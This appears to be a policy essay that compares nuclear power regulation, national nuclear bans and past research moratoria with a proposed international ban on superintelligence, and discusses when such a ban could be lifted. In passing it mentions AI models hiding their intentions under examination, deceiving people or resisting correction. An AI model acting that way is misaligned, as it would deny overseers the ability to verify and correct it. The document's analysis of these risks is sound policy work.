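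The 30 percent figure covers only a building that accounted for 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost, so it is a mistake to quote it, as people sometimes do, as regulation's share of the rise in nuclear costs. It also leaves out any design changes that engineers made to satisfy the NRC and any loss of morale among workers who repeatedly had to redo work. Regulation's full share could be well above 30 percent, but the study does not support attributing the whole rise to it.

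### Was regulation the main cause?

Electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. In the 2011 article *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Jonathan Koomey and Nate Hultman show that demand grew by about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, then by about 3 percent after the oil shocks. A utility that planned for ten years of 7 percent growth expected demand to rise by 97 percent, but at 3 percent it rose by only 34 percent. American utilities normally aim to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than their customers need at peak times. By 1975 they had 35 percent more, and the surplus stayed at 30 percent or above until 1984.

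Interest rates reached about 20 percent around 1980, just as many half-built plants needed more money. A 1978 law also opened electricity generation to independent companies. Their investors would have to bear any cost overruns, which utilities had usually passed on to their customers.

The timing of the cancellations supports this account. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40 percent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead that the accident turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the American fleet. The accident did make a recovery harder, but new orders had almost stopped before it happened, so it is unlikely to have been the main reason for the decline.

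That finding is stronger evidence against the accident as a cause than against regulation, because the rules had been tightening since about 1970 and could have contributed to the early cancellations too. An official study, *Nuclear plant cancellations*, lists problems with demand, finance and regulation together. These problems also made one another worse. When rules delayed a plant, its owner paid more interest, and weak demand gave owners less reason to hurry.

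Management also made a large difference. Federal rules were the same for every utility, yet some plants of the mid-1980s cost four times as much as others. Florida Power & Light finished the second reactor at St. Lucie in 1983, after six years. It cost about 50 percent more than a nearly identical reactor from 1976, a rough measure of what stricter rules and other changes cost a competent builder. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar judgement in a 1984 report, quoted in the National Academies' *Nuclear Power* (1992). The office blamed financial risks, rising regulatory requirements and public opposition, but noted that enough utilities had built plants safely at acceptable cost to show that the difficulties could be overcome.

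On this evidence, regulation was a major cause of the rise in American costs and one of several causes of the collapse in orders. More recent projects suggest that cost problems can persist after licensing reform. The combined licence was in place when utilities began two reactors at V.C. Summer in South Carolina and two at Vogtle in Georgia. The owners abandoned the V.C. Summer project in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The Vogtle project cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Concrete work at the two sites went eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed.

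### Reactors that opened after 1978

Writers on AI often use the American case to show that regulation can stop a technology. Scott Alexander writes in *Pause For Thought*, a review of a 2023 debate on pausing AI, that the NRC kept any nuclear plant from being built in the United States between 1975 and 2023. Others give 1978 as the starting date.

About 50 American reactors began commercial operation between 1980 and 1996, and the Tennessee Valley Authority opened another in 2016, Watts Bar 2, which it had begun building in 1973. Nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from about 11 percent in 1980 to a peak of about 23 percent in 1995. But new projects stopped. The NRC issued no construction permit for a power reactor between 1979 and 2012, when it licensed the new reactors at Vogtle. The first of those opened in 2023.

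### Bans in Europe, Japan and California

The United States never banned nuclear power nationally. Several other governments did, or came close.

| Place | Start | Stated term or condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1976 | Until the federal government approves a proven way to dispose of nuclear waste | Still in force |
| Austria | 1978 | None | In the constitution since 1999; still in force |
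| Sweden | 1980 | All reactors to close by 2010 | Six of twelve still run; new reactors legal again since 2011 |
| Italy | 1987 | Five-year moratorium on new plants | All plants closed by 1990; voters blocked a return in 2011; government approved a bill to return in 2025 |
| Switzerland | 1990 | Ten-year moratorium on new plants | Expired on schedule; nobody built a plant |
| Belgium | 2003 | Each reactor to close after 40 years | Five of seven closed; parliament repealed the phase-out in 2025 |
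| Germany | March 2011 | Three-month shutdown of the oldest reactors | Became a full phase-out; last reactors closed in April 2023 |
| Japan | 2011–2012 | Reactors may restart after meeting new safety standards | 14 had restarted by the end of 2025 |
| Switzerland | 2018 | None; existing reactors may run while safe | Government asked parliament in 2025 to lift the ban |

Austria's ban followed the closest vote and has been the most durable. In November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start a finished plant at Zwentendorf, and opponents won by fewer than 30,000 votes out of more than three million. Parliament then banned nuclear power. The country had plenty of hydroelectricity and never depended on reactors, so it gave up little by keeping the ban.

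Sweden's law went furthest in restricting preparation for new reactors. Voters chose a gradual phase-out of nuclear power in 1980, and parliament set 2010 as the end date. From 1987 the law forbade anyone to draw up construction plans, calculate costs or order equipment for the purpose of building a new reactor in the country. Opponents called it the "thought ban". University research remained legal because it was not done to build a reactor. Parliament repealed the ban on preparation in 2006 and legalised replacement reactors from 2011. By then the 2010 end date had passed, and ten of the twelve reactors were still running.

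In November 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster in the Soviet Union, Italians voted to abolish some of the government's powers and incentives for placing nuclear plants. The vote was not directly on a ban, but the government took it as a rejection of nuclear power, imposed the moratorium and closed the remaining reactors. Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to restart the programme in 2009, but 94 percent of those who voted in a June 2011 referendum, three months after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, rejected its plans.

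In Germany, a temporary measure quickly became permanent. A centre-left government passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power gradually, but in late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by 8 to 14 years. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Three days later Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on the extension, and the government ordered the oldest reactors to shut down.

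The Reactor Safety Commission, which advises the German government, reported in May that German plants were fairly robust. An ethics commission recommended closing them all within ten years anyway. At the end of June parliament voted to close eight reactors permanently and the other nine by the end of 2022. By then the Greens had won a state election in Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed for almost six decades. Courts later found that the moratorium had been unlawful for one utility's plant, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out. When Russia cut off gas supplies in 2022, the government kept the last three reactors running only three and a half months longer.

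Japan never passed a law against nuclear power. It had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident. Operators shut them down one by one for routine inspections and could not get permission to restart them, and all were idle by May 2012. Parliament replaced the old regulator, which had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and in July 2013 the new one issued stricter standards on earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power. Operators had to pass a review for each reactor and, in practice, get local leaders' consent. Two reactors ran for about a year under interim rules, and the first restarted under the new standards in August 2015.

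The restarts have been slow, and not every reactor has met the standards. In 2024 the regulator refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath, and courts have temporarily stopped other reactors. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric Power, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor for the first time since the disaster. Japan had a strong reason to persist because it was paying heavily for imported gas and coal to replace the lost power.

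California's ban predates the famous accidents. In 1976 activists put a strict anti-nuclear measure on the ballot, and the legislature passed a milder law days before the vote. The law forbids new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste. The US Supreme Court upheld it in 1983, accepting that the state was protecting itself against economic risk rather than regulating radiation safety, which is a federal matter.

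After fifty years, California's condition for lifting its ban remains unmet. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the national waste site in 1987, but Nevada fought the plan, and the Obama administration stopped funding it. The obstacle has been largely political, since Finland has built a deep repository for its own waste. California's ban can therefore last indefinitely because others cannot agree on where to put the waste. The state has been more flexible about its existing plant, Diablo Canyon. It planned to close the plant by 2025, but voted in 2022 to keep it open until 2030 because it feared power shortages.

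### Countries that kept building

No ban on nuclear power was global. In the mid-1980s, when American utilities were abandoning half-built plants, there were 342 nuclear power plants in 26 countries and another 146 under construction, according to the Wilson Quarterly.

France decided in 1974 to replace imported oil with nuclear power, and one state utility built several dozen reactors to a few standard designs. The utility slowed construction in the 1990s because it had enough reactors, and it had trouble when it started building again. Its reactor at Flamanville opened in 2024, twelve years late. A 2015 law called for nuclear power's share of French electricity to fall to 50 percent, but parliament dropped that target in 2023.

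South Korea and China have built more steadily. The Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet* attributes their lower costs to building mature designs in long series. Both countries also had interruptions. President Moon Jae-in announced in 2017 that South Korea would phase out nuclear power, but a panel of citizens voted to finish two reactors already under construction, and his successor reversed the policy in 2022. China stopped approving new plants five days after the Fukushima accident began. It inspected its existing reactors, tightened its standards and resumed approvals in October 2012, though only for sites on the coast. The Chinese government had wanted nuclear power throughout, and it ended the pause once officials had completed the review they had promised.

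### The rules loosen, 2024–2026

In the United States, reactors had been closing since the early 2010s because of cheap natural gas and weak electricity demand. One was the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which shut down in September 2019 even though its licence ran until 2034, according to Physics Today. Five years later its owner, Constellation, announced it would reopen the reactor and sell the power to Microsoft for 20 years. AI data centres had helped end two decades of nearly flat electricity demand.

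Congress had other motives, including climate change and competition with Russian and Chinese reactor exports. The ADVANCE Act passed the Senate 88 to 2, and President Joe Biden signed it on 9 July 2024. The act directed the NRC to license reactors faster, simplify environmental reviews and charge developers of advanced reactors less. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, it also relaxed the old ban on majority foreign ownership of American nuclear plants. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *December Regulatory Implementation Summary* (2025) reports that the NRC had completed 30 of the 36 tasks it was tracking under the act by the end of November 2025.

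Nuclear News' *NRC cuts fees by 50 percent for advanced reactor applicants* (2025) gives the new rate as $148 an hour, down from $318. A review that took 100,000 hours would cost $14.8 million instead of $31.8 million. The $17 million saving would help a start-up but is negligible beside the $30 billion cost of Vogtle. Faster and more predictable decisions are worth much more, because they reduce interest and rework.

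The act also changed the NRC's purpose. The agency's new mission statement still puts public health and safety first, but also includes "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. Congress had created the NRC to separate regulation from promotion, and this change moves it slightly back toward combining them, as the old AEC did.

President Donald Trump went further with four executive orders on 23 May 2025. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider ALARA and its underlying assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. It set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. The orders cited energy security, foreign competition and the power needs of AI. Three weeks later Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners, which raised doubts about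 whether the agency could still refuse an unsafe proposal. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, find that the recent reforms are producing real gains in efficiency, but warn that careless further changes could damage public confidence and the NRC's independence, which the industry has needed in order to grow.

American states have been repealing their own bans. Wisconsin did so in 2016, followed by Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia. In 1987 Illinois banned new plants until the federal government could dispose of the waste, the same condition as in California. It legalised small reactors through a 2023 law and large ones through a law that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in January 2026, mainly to meet growing electricity demand without burning more fossil fuel. Legislators dropped the condition even though there was still no waste site.

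European governments changed course mostly because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Belgium first agreed to run its two newest reactors ten years longer, until 2035, and then repealed its phase-out law in May 2025 by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. The vote came too late for several reactors, whose owner had already prepared to close them and did not want to keep running them. The Swiss government said its proposal to lift the ban was needed to secure winter electricity, and it was also responding to a citizens' petition. Swiss voters could still reject a change in a referendum. In Italy, Giorgia Meloni's government wants small modern reactors to reduce the country's dependence on imported gas.

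The World Bank had financed only one nuclear plant, in Italy in 1959, and for decades afterwards it declined to support others. In June 2025 its board agreed to end that policy. Ajay Banga, the bank's president, argued that developing countries would need more than twice as much electricity by 2035. The United States, the bank's largest shareholder, had pressed for the change, and Germany's new government had softened the country's long-standing opposition. The bank said it would begin by helping countries extend the lives of existing reactors and improve their grids, and by supporting the development of small reactors.

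## How far does the comparison with nuclear power hold?

Jeffrey Heninger and Matthew Barnett use the history of nuclear power to predict what could happen to AI. Heninger finds that history reassuring, because the United States held back a major technology for decades and ordinary life went on. Barnett sees a warning in it, because some restrictions lasted far longer than anyone had planned.

### Heninger's case for an uneventful stop

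Heninger (2023), in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, answers critics who expect that a long halt to AI would end in a police state or in decline. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that no American nuclear plant begun after that year would open until 2023. In 1973, the Atomic Energy Commission had projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. The listener might have guessed that a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a world government was coming. Instead, regulators tightened the rules until new plants were no longer profitable, nuclear power levelled off at about 20 percent, and the rest of the economy kept growing.

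Heninger then argues that a technology suppressed in its main centre tends to stall elsewhere, because clusters of innovation are hard to rebuild. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, which produces 2 megawatts of heat, follows a 7-megawatt reactor that ran at Oak Ridge from 1965 to 1969. Its pebble-bed reactor follows a German one from 1967. He also points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when Russia and China relaxed their testing rules and approved vaccines first, but their vaccines were less effective than the West's. Since frontier AI depends on a few companies and expensive hardware, he concludes that existing institutions could stop it for a long time in the same undramatic way.

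Some supporters of a ban draw this lesson from a history they regret. Yudkowsky and Soares think the United States essentially destroyed its nuclear industry with onerous rules. They argue in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that it would be absurd to hold back medicine, housing and energy but not a technology that would kill everyone.

Both arguments overstate the effect of regulation, because weak demand and high interest rates also helped to end American reactor orders. AI companies have eager customers and investors, so similar rules would probably slow them less.

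Heninger's claim about innovation moving abroad is half right, because construction moved to China but much of the invention had happened elsewhere. *How Innovative Is China in Nuclear Power?* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank ITIF, estimates that China is probably 10 to 15 years ahead of the United States in its ability to deploy the newest generation of reactors. China approved its first nuclear power station only in 1981, but by 2024 it had 56 reactors and was building 27 more. Chinese firms relied heavily on foreign designs. Westinghouse handed over thousands of documents under a 2008 agreement, and hackers working with the Chinese military stole more in 2010.

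A developer could break an AI ban using only old methods, because training an old type of model on far more chips produces a more capable model, whereas building another reactor to an old design doesn't produce a better reactor. Catching up can take decades, as it did for China in nuclear power, so the danger is greater for a thirty-year ban than for a ten-year one.

### Barnett's three routes to an indefinite ban

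In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett put the chance of an indefinite ban at between 10 and 50 percent. He meant legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date, though they need not last forever. He described three ways it could happen:

- Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning.
- They could impose a temporary pause and then extend it. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became a full phase-out.
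- They could leave AI legal but keep tightening the rules until hardly anyone could build it. Barnett's example of this regulatory ratchet is American nuclear power.

An extended pause or a ratchet could produce a lasting ban even if most of its early supporters wanted a short one. Barnett expects a pause to be extended by default. He doubts that companies required to prove their systems safe could do so within decades, because a model might hide its intentions even under close examination. Meanwhile, chips and better methods would accumulate, so ending the pause could cause a sudden jump in capability, and governments would grow more reluctant to risk it. California's nuclear ban has stayed in force in a similar way, because its condition about nuclear waste has not been met.

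Some temporary halts last longer than planned, but others do not. Italy's five-year nuclear moratorium outlasted its term, while Switzerland's ten-year one expired on schedule, and China resumed approving reactors once it had finished its safety review. Barnett himself lists moratoriums that scientists or governments soon lifted, including the 1974 one on combining DNA from different organisms. His range of 10 to 50 percent is a personal estimate, and these cases do little to narrow it.

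The ratchet would probably work less well on AI than it did on reactors. It hurt American utilities most when rules changed during construction, which took years. A frontier training run takes months, so a new rule would often arrive between runs and leave less work to redo. Regulators who wanted to stop AI would probably have to refuse permission openly. Governments can also loosen rules when demand is strong enough. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that efforts to fast-track nuclear projects for AI raise serious safety concerns.

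### What they disagree about

Heninger and Barnett agree that ordinary laws and regulators might hold AI back for several decades. Heninger cites Barnett's ratchet as a possible route to a fifty-year stop. For longer periods, Barnett expects falling training costs to leave governments with a choice between giving up the ban and building a police state. Heninger doubts that a police state would last any longer. In his view, an institution survives if it lasts one generation and persuades the next that it is worth keeping.

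They also disagree about whether a long stop would be good, which depends on how the world would fare without advanced AI. The writer Scott Alexander thought there was about a 20 percent chance that AI would destroy the world. But he also thought that without AI, there was at least a 50 percent chance that humanity would be dead or its societies in steep decline within a hundred years. On those numbers, a permanent ban looks worse than the risk it prevents. Heninger considers the second figure far too high and expects other technologies to keep improving life. Barnett replies that extra years of safety research become less valuable as a pause goes on, while the losses to medicine and prosperity may keep growing. One reader of Heninger's post objected that most of the people they love would die of old age within fifty years.

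Barnett has since become more doubtful that anyone can steer the technology. In 2025 Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, published *The future of AI is already written*, an essay that *Water Above the Ocean* attributes to Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. The essay holds that full automation is inevitable, in which case a ban could only delay it. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects this fatalism and argues that people can still choose which technologies to develop first.

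### Comparing the two technologies

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI | Effect on an AI ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | Easier at first, harder as methods improve |
| Ease of copying | Every reactor needs new equipment and fuel | A finished model is a file | Harder |
| Visibility of violations | A reactor is obvious during construction | A data centre also has lawful uses | Harder |
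| Size of the benefit | Cheaper, cleaner electricity | Possibly much faster growth and military power | Harder |
| Substitutes | Coal, gas and renewables | People and existing models | Easier |
| Who bears an accident | Mainly the surrounding region | Possibly everyone | Mixed |
| Speed of change | Designs last for decades | New models appear every few months | Harder |

Klyman and Piliero call the need for scarce inputs the one fortunate similarity. By their figures, the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's computing power. However, a bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did decades ago, while better methods keep reducing the computation a model needs. If the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA watches for fell by two thirds each year, as computation might, it would be about 0.14 grams after ten years, which is too little for inspectors to track.

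Copying is a bigger problem. Moving reactors or centrifuges across a border attracts attention, but anyone can download models that are about a generation behind the best, and cheap further training can remove their safeguards. Another reader of Heninger's post pointed out that governments failed to stop alcohol, drugs and pirated films, which people can produce or copy with few resources. Training a frontier model still resembles building a reactor, but keeping an illegal copy of the model is more like piracy. Violations are also harder to detect. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations*, a summary of case studies by the research group AI Impacts, notes that a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine.

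The benefits of nuclear power were modest by comparison. In the AI Impacts case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger supposes that under better rules, reactors could undercut coal by $20 per megawatt-hour. If they replaced coal for a fifth of American electricity, the country would save $16 billion a year, or about 4 percent of what it spends on electricity. Cleaner air could also prevent up to 20,000 early deaths a year, but no company can charge for that. AI companies can collect more of the value they create, so they have more reason to lobby.

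In 2023 Heninger guessed that officials expected AI to add perhaps one percentage point to economic growth, not the 20 percent or more that some enthusiasts predict. In the roughly $30 trillion American economy, one point is about $300 billion a year. That is nearly twenty times the nuclear saving, and the loss from a ban would grow every year. Officials probably expect more from AI now, since the American president rejects international rules partly because he fears losing a race with China.

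Governments can more easily accept the losses from restricting a technology when people have a substitute. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. Avoiding nuclear waste and accidents was worth only $0.2 billion. Germans still had electricity, so few would have noticed these losses directly. Under an AI ban, people could keep using existing models, and *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that most would notice only that ChatGPT changed less often. This would help a ban keep domestic support, but older models would be a poor substitute if a rival gained a military advantage from forbidden AI.

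Nuclear risk is also more local than the risk from superintelligence. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that communities will not accept new plants if they have to bear all the risks. Local campaigns, such as those at Bodega Bay in California and Wyhl in Germany, grew into national anti-nuclear movements. Data centres provoke local opposition too, and *The axis of US decline* reports that about two hundred environmental groups demanded a halt to new ones in the United States. But moving a data centre to another country would satisfy its neighbours without reducing the risk from superintelligence.

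A shared danger gives all governments a reason to cooperate, but it also raises the standard a ban must meet. The risk from nuclear power grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, so stopping half of them removes about half the risk. But a single AI system might endanger the whole world. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations* concludes that in that case, controls as successful as those on nuclear power would still be inadequate.

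Regulators would also have less time. Japan took 28 months after the Fukushima accident to issue new safety standards, and the reactors hardly changed in that time. If AI methods become three times as efficient each year, the computation needed for a given model falls by a factor of 13 in 28 months.

### Weapons control, reactor licensing and research bans

People who compare AI with "nuclear" may be referring to any of three kinds of control, each relevant to a different part of a ban.

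Nuclear weapons control restrains states through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, safeguards and export controls. These are the best precedent for chip inspections, rules on treaty withdrawal and limits based on breakout time. UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew on this history when he proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA.

Reactor licensing, which restrains companies inside one country, is the closest parallel to permits for medium-sized training runs and to OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's suggestion of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI. Heninger and Barnett take their main nuclear examples from domestic rules on power stations. These are good evidence about how voters, companies and regulators behave within a country, but weak evidence about whether rival states would keep a treaty.

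Past research bans are the only direct precedent for the MIRI draft's restrictions on research, but they are also the weakest. Occupying armies enforced the bans in Germany and Japan, and Sweden's "thought ban" did not restrict university research. American secrecy was strict, but the government already owned the nuclear programme. In AI, by contrast, Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models that companies built in 2023 and only two that governments built. When reactor construction stalled in the United States, scientists could still publish most nuclear physics. An AI ban would have to stop research much closer to what universities and companies normally do.

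Scientists can also restrain themselves through shared norms, but these may be fragile. Climate scientists long avoided research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit warming). According to *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations*, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold. A taboo on AI research would be harder to establish, because many people have already built careers in the field.

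Klyman and Piliero suggest looking beyond nuclear precedents. They cite the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which let both navies keep their ships but restricted dangerous manoeuvres. A similar AI agreement might require advance notice of large training runs. It would probably be easier to negotiate than a ban, but it would not stop the runs.

### National limits and a worldwide ban

The most serious objection to the comparison is that governments slowed nuclear power country by country and never stopped it worldwide. Italy closed all of its reactors while France kept getting about 70 percent of its electricity from its own. Italians who wanted no reactors at home could get that without French agreement. But stopping AI research in Italy would not protect Italians from a superintelligence built in another country. Italy would give up the benefits and still face most of the danger,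 so each government has a reason to wait for the others.

Heninger's partial answer is that few countries can do frontier research and that the United States can enforce its laws far beyond its borders. It prosecuted the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried although he had moved his business to the Bahamas, and it had football officials from several countries arrested in Switzerland. These examples show that a researcher who moved to a friendly country might not escape prosecution, but they don't show how to restrain the Chinese government.

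One commenter on Barnett's essay named ten governments that could compete in AI, gave each a 20 percent chance of agreeing to pause, and multiplied these to get a chance of about one in ten million that all ten would agree. Another commenter objected that the decisions would not be independent, because every government would see the same evidence about the danger. That is a good objection, especially if an agreement between the United States and China would bring in most of the others, though those two would still both have to agree.

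Nobody seriously tried to stop France or China from building reactors, so the spread of reactors does not prove that a worldwide ban is impossible. Governments did try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and only about ten countries have them, far fewer than could have built them. Arms controllers can reasonably call that a success, but it would be a failure by the standard of the MIRI draft, under which nobody may build superintelligence even once. The Baruch Plan, the nearest nuclear precedent for a worldwide ban, never took effect.

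## When and how could the ban be relaxed?

Many supporters of a ban want it to end eventually. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reads them as wanting humanity to build superintelligence after a very long delay. Before lifting the ban, governments would have to decide whether superintelligence had become safe enough to build, without having one to test.

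### The published conditions

The October 2025 statement sets two conditions for lifting a prohibition. Scher and colleagues suggest other conditions for the MIRI draft but leave the details open. Several of these concern alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Neither document specifies who would judge whether its conditions are met. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council would presumably decide, with advice from the technical body.

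| Condition | Source | Possible evidence | Could anyone meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad scientific consensus on safety | 2025 statement | Surveys of researchers; reports by scientific academies | Perhaps, if the required majority is well short of unanimity |
| Strong public buy-in | 2025 statement | Polls, referendums, votes in parliament | Yes in one country; no obvious test worldwide |
| A years-long record of solving alignment problems | MIRI draft | Published results on permitted models | Yes for weak models, which may not show the worst problems |
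| Consensus that alignment methods work on superintelligence | MIRI draft | Theory, and trends across models of increasing capability | Doubtful without building stronger systems |
| Strong controls on misuse and spread | MIRI draft | Security audits; staged attacks; inspection records | Yes |
| A cautious, globally monitored AI project | MIRI draft | The project's own rules and inspections | Yes, if the United States and China will share control |

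Scientific consensus is hard to define. The 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite found no consensus on safety. A ban could also change the result of such a survey without any new evidence. Many researchers who work on making AI more capable would leave for other fields, so safety specialists, who tend to worry more, would make up a larger share of those who remained.

A deeper problem with the alignment conditions is that Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, where people could not recover from a failure, but their draft forbids building such systems. Ten years of success with small models would be useful evidence, yet somebody would still have to judge whether the same methods would work on a model far more capable than any researchers had studied.

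Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use the time to enhance human intelligence, because they think today's researchers are not clever enough to solve alignment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, discusses this plan in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development. He expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop it, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. Copying human brains into software might eventually be faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly.

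An international judge would also need access to secrets. Inside one country, a company could show a regulator why its next model was safe, and the regulator could keep the details from competitors. Carlsmith thinks this would be much harder between rival countries. If the United States had to explain its methods to a body with Chinese staff, it would assume that China would soon have them and that any secret Chinese project could use them. The MIRI draft would create this situation even for medium-sized training runs. Developers would have to show inspectors all their code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Even though the inspectors could not take data away, they could remember what they read.

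### Lifting the ban too early, or never

Governments could lift the ban too early because a company made a persuasive but mistaken case for safety, because they had lost patience, or because they feared that a secret project would succeed. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to weigh that last risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Carlsmith calculates that if methods kept improving at their past rate, a group with a tenth of a leading developer's computing power could match the developer's paused models in a little over two years. Progress would probably slow under a ban, but a government that suspected a rival of running a secret project might not count on that. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the ban's supporters believe, lifting the ban too early could be impossible to undo.

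Governments could also make the opposite mistake and never lift the ban, even after the technology has become safe enough to be worth building. People would lose its benefits permanently. Officials may still prefer to wait, for the same reasons that nuclear regulators tighten rules more often than they loosen them.

Matthew Barnett predicts in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that governments would extend a temporary ban by default. He assumes that companies would have to prove their systems safe, which he doubts they could do within decades, but lawmakers could set a lower standard. Regulators approve aircraft and nuclear reactors based on detailed safety cases (structured arguments with test results) and accept that some risk remains. Carlsmith wants AI developers to provide safety cases at least as detailed, with a neutral body to check them. He also warns against very high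 absolute standards, such as formal proof or near-total consensus, because waiting has risks too. He thinks the decision should depend on how much safer another year would make the technology and on the downsides of waiting that long.

Carlsmith also doubts that a permanent ban is possible. He expects people to get around restrictions on AI, so the world would eventually have to deal with superintelligence. If he is right, a ban that governments refuse to lift would still collapse, perhaps when the least careful developer was ready to take advantage.

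Barnett's prediction therefore depends heavily on the treaty's wording. The MIRI condition about a record of solved problems would let governments act on evidence as it accumulates. The condition about methods for superintelligence is closer to the proof he has in mind, and could stay unmet for as long as California's condition on nuclear waste has.

### Two research moratoria that ended

Barnett lists the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research among those that were quickly lifted, but the 1974 moratorium fits that description much better.

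Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues to put off certain experiments. They worried most about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, making them produce toxins, or inserting DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer. Researchers generally used a strain of *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg's group feared that an altered strain might escape and infect people.

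In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines for the researchers it funded. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and prohibited six kinds of experiment.

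Scientists resumed at that point because they thought the precautions would contain the hazard, though they still had little direct evidence about it. Better evidence came over the next few years. Volunteers swallowed the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which survived only briefly in their guts. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacteria and exposed mice to them. The mice almost never became infected, although tiny amounts of the virus itself could infect them. No laboratory worker was known to have fallen ill from a recombinant organism. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages from 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions or were exempt. Companies had also begun to see commercial uses, and American regulators approved human insulin from modified bacteria in 1982.

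Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The dispute concerned experiments that could make dangerous viruses more harmful or easier to catch. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the US government stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS or MERS viruses, and asked researchers who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The NIH later exempted several projects.

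The government commissioned a study of risks and benefits, more than 1,000 pages long, and an advisory board concluded in 2016 that a small share of the research needed extra oversight. In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause. A federal panel would now review the most dangerous proposals before funding, asking whether a safer experiment could answer the same question and whether the benefits justified the risk. Officials had decided that a review could separate acceptable projects from unacceptable ones, although they had not shown that the experiments were safe.

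That settlement did not last. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects, mostly out of public view. The COVID-19 pandemic then revived the debate, because some scientists and politicians suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, which is still disputed. In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. The day before it did, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran. He also suspended funding for such work elsewhere until officials wrote a replacement policy. He gave them 120 days, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

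Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a relaxation is more likely to last when the main fear can be tested safely. Biologists could test their main fear about recombinant DNA on mice, and the relaxation that followed has largely held. Nobody could safely test whether an enhanced flu virus would start a pandemic, so the 2017 decision rested on trust in a procedure and did not last once that trust weakened. Superintelligence looks more like the flu virus, because researchers can test whether small models deceive people or resist correction, but they cannot safely release a superintelligence to see what it does.

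### The cost of waiting

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but so, eventually, will the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if everybody kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises their life expectancy when

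(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

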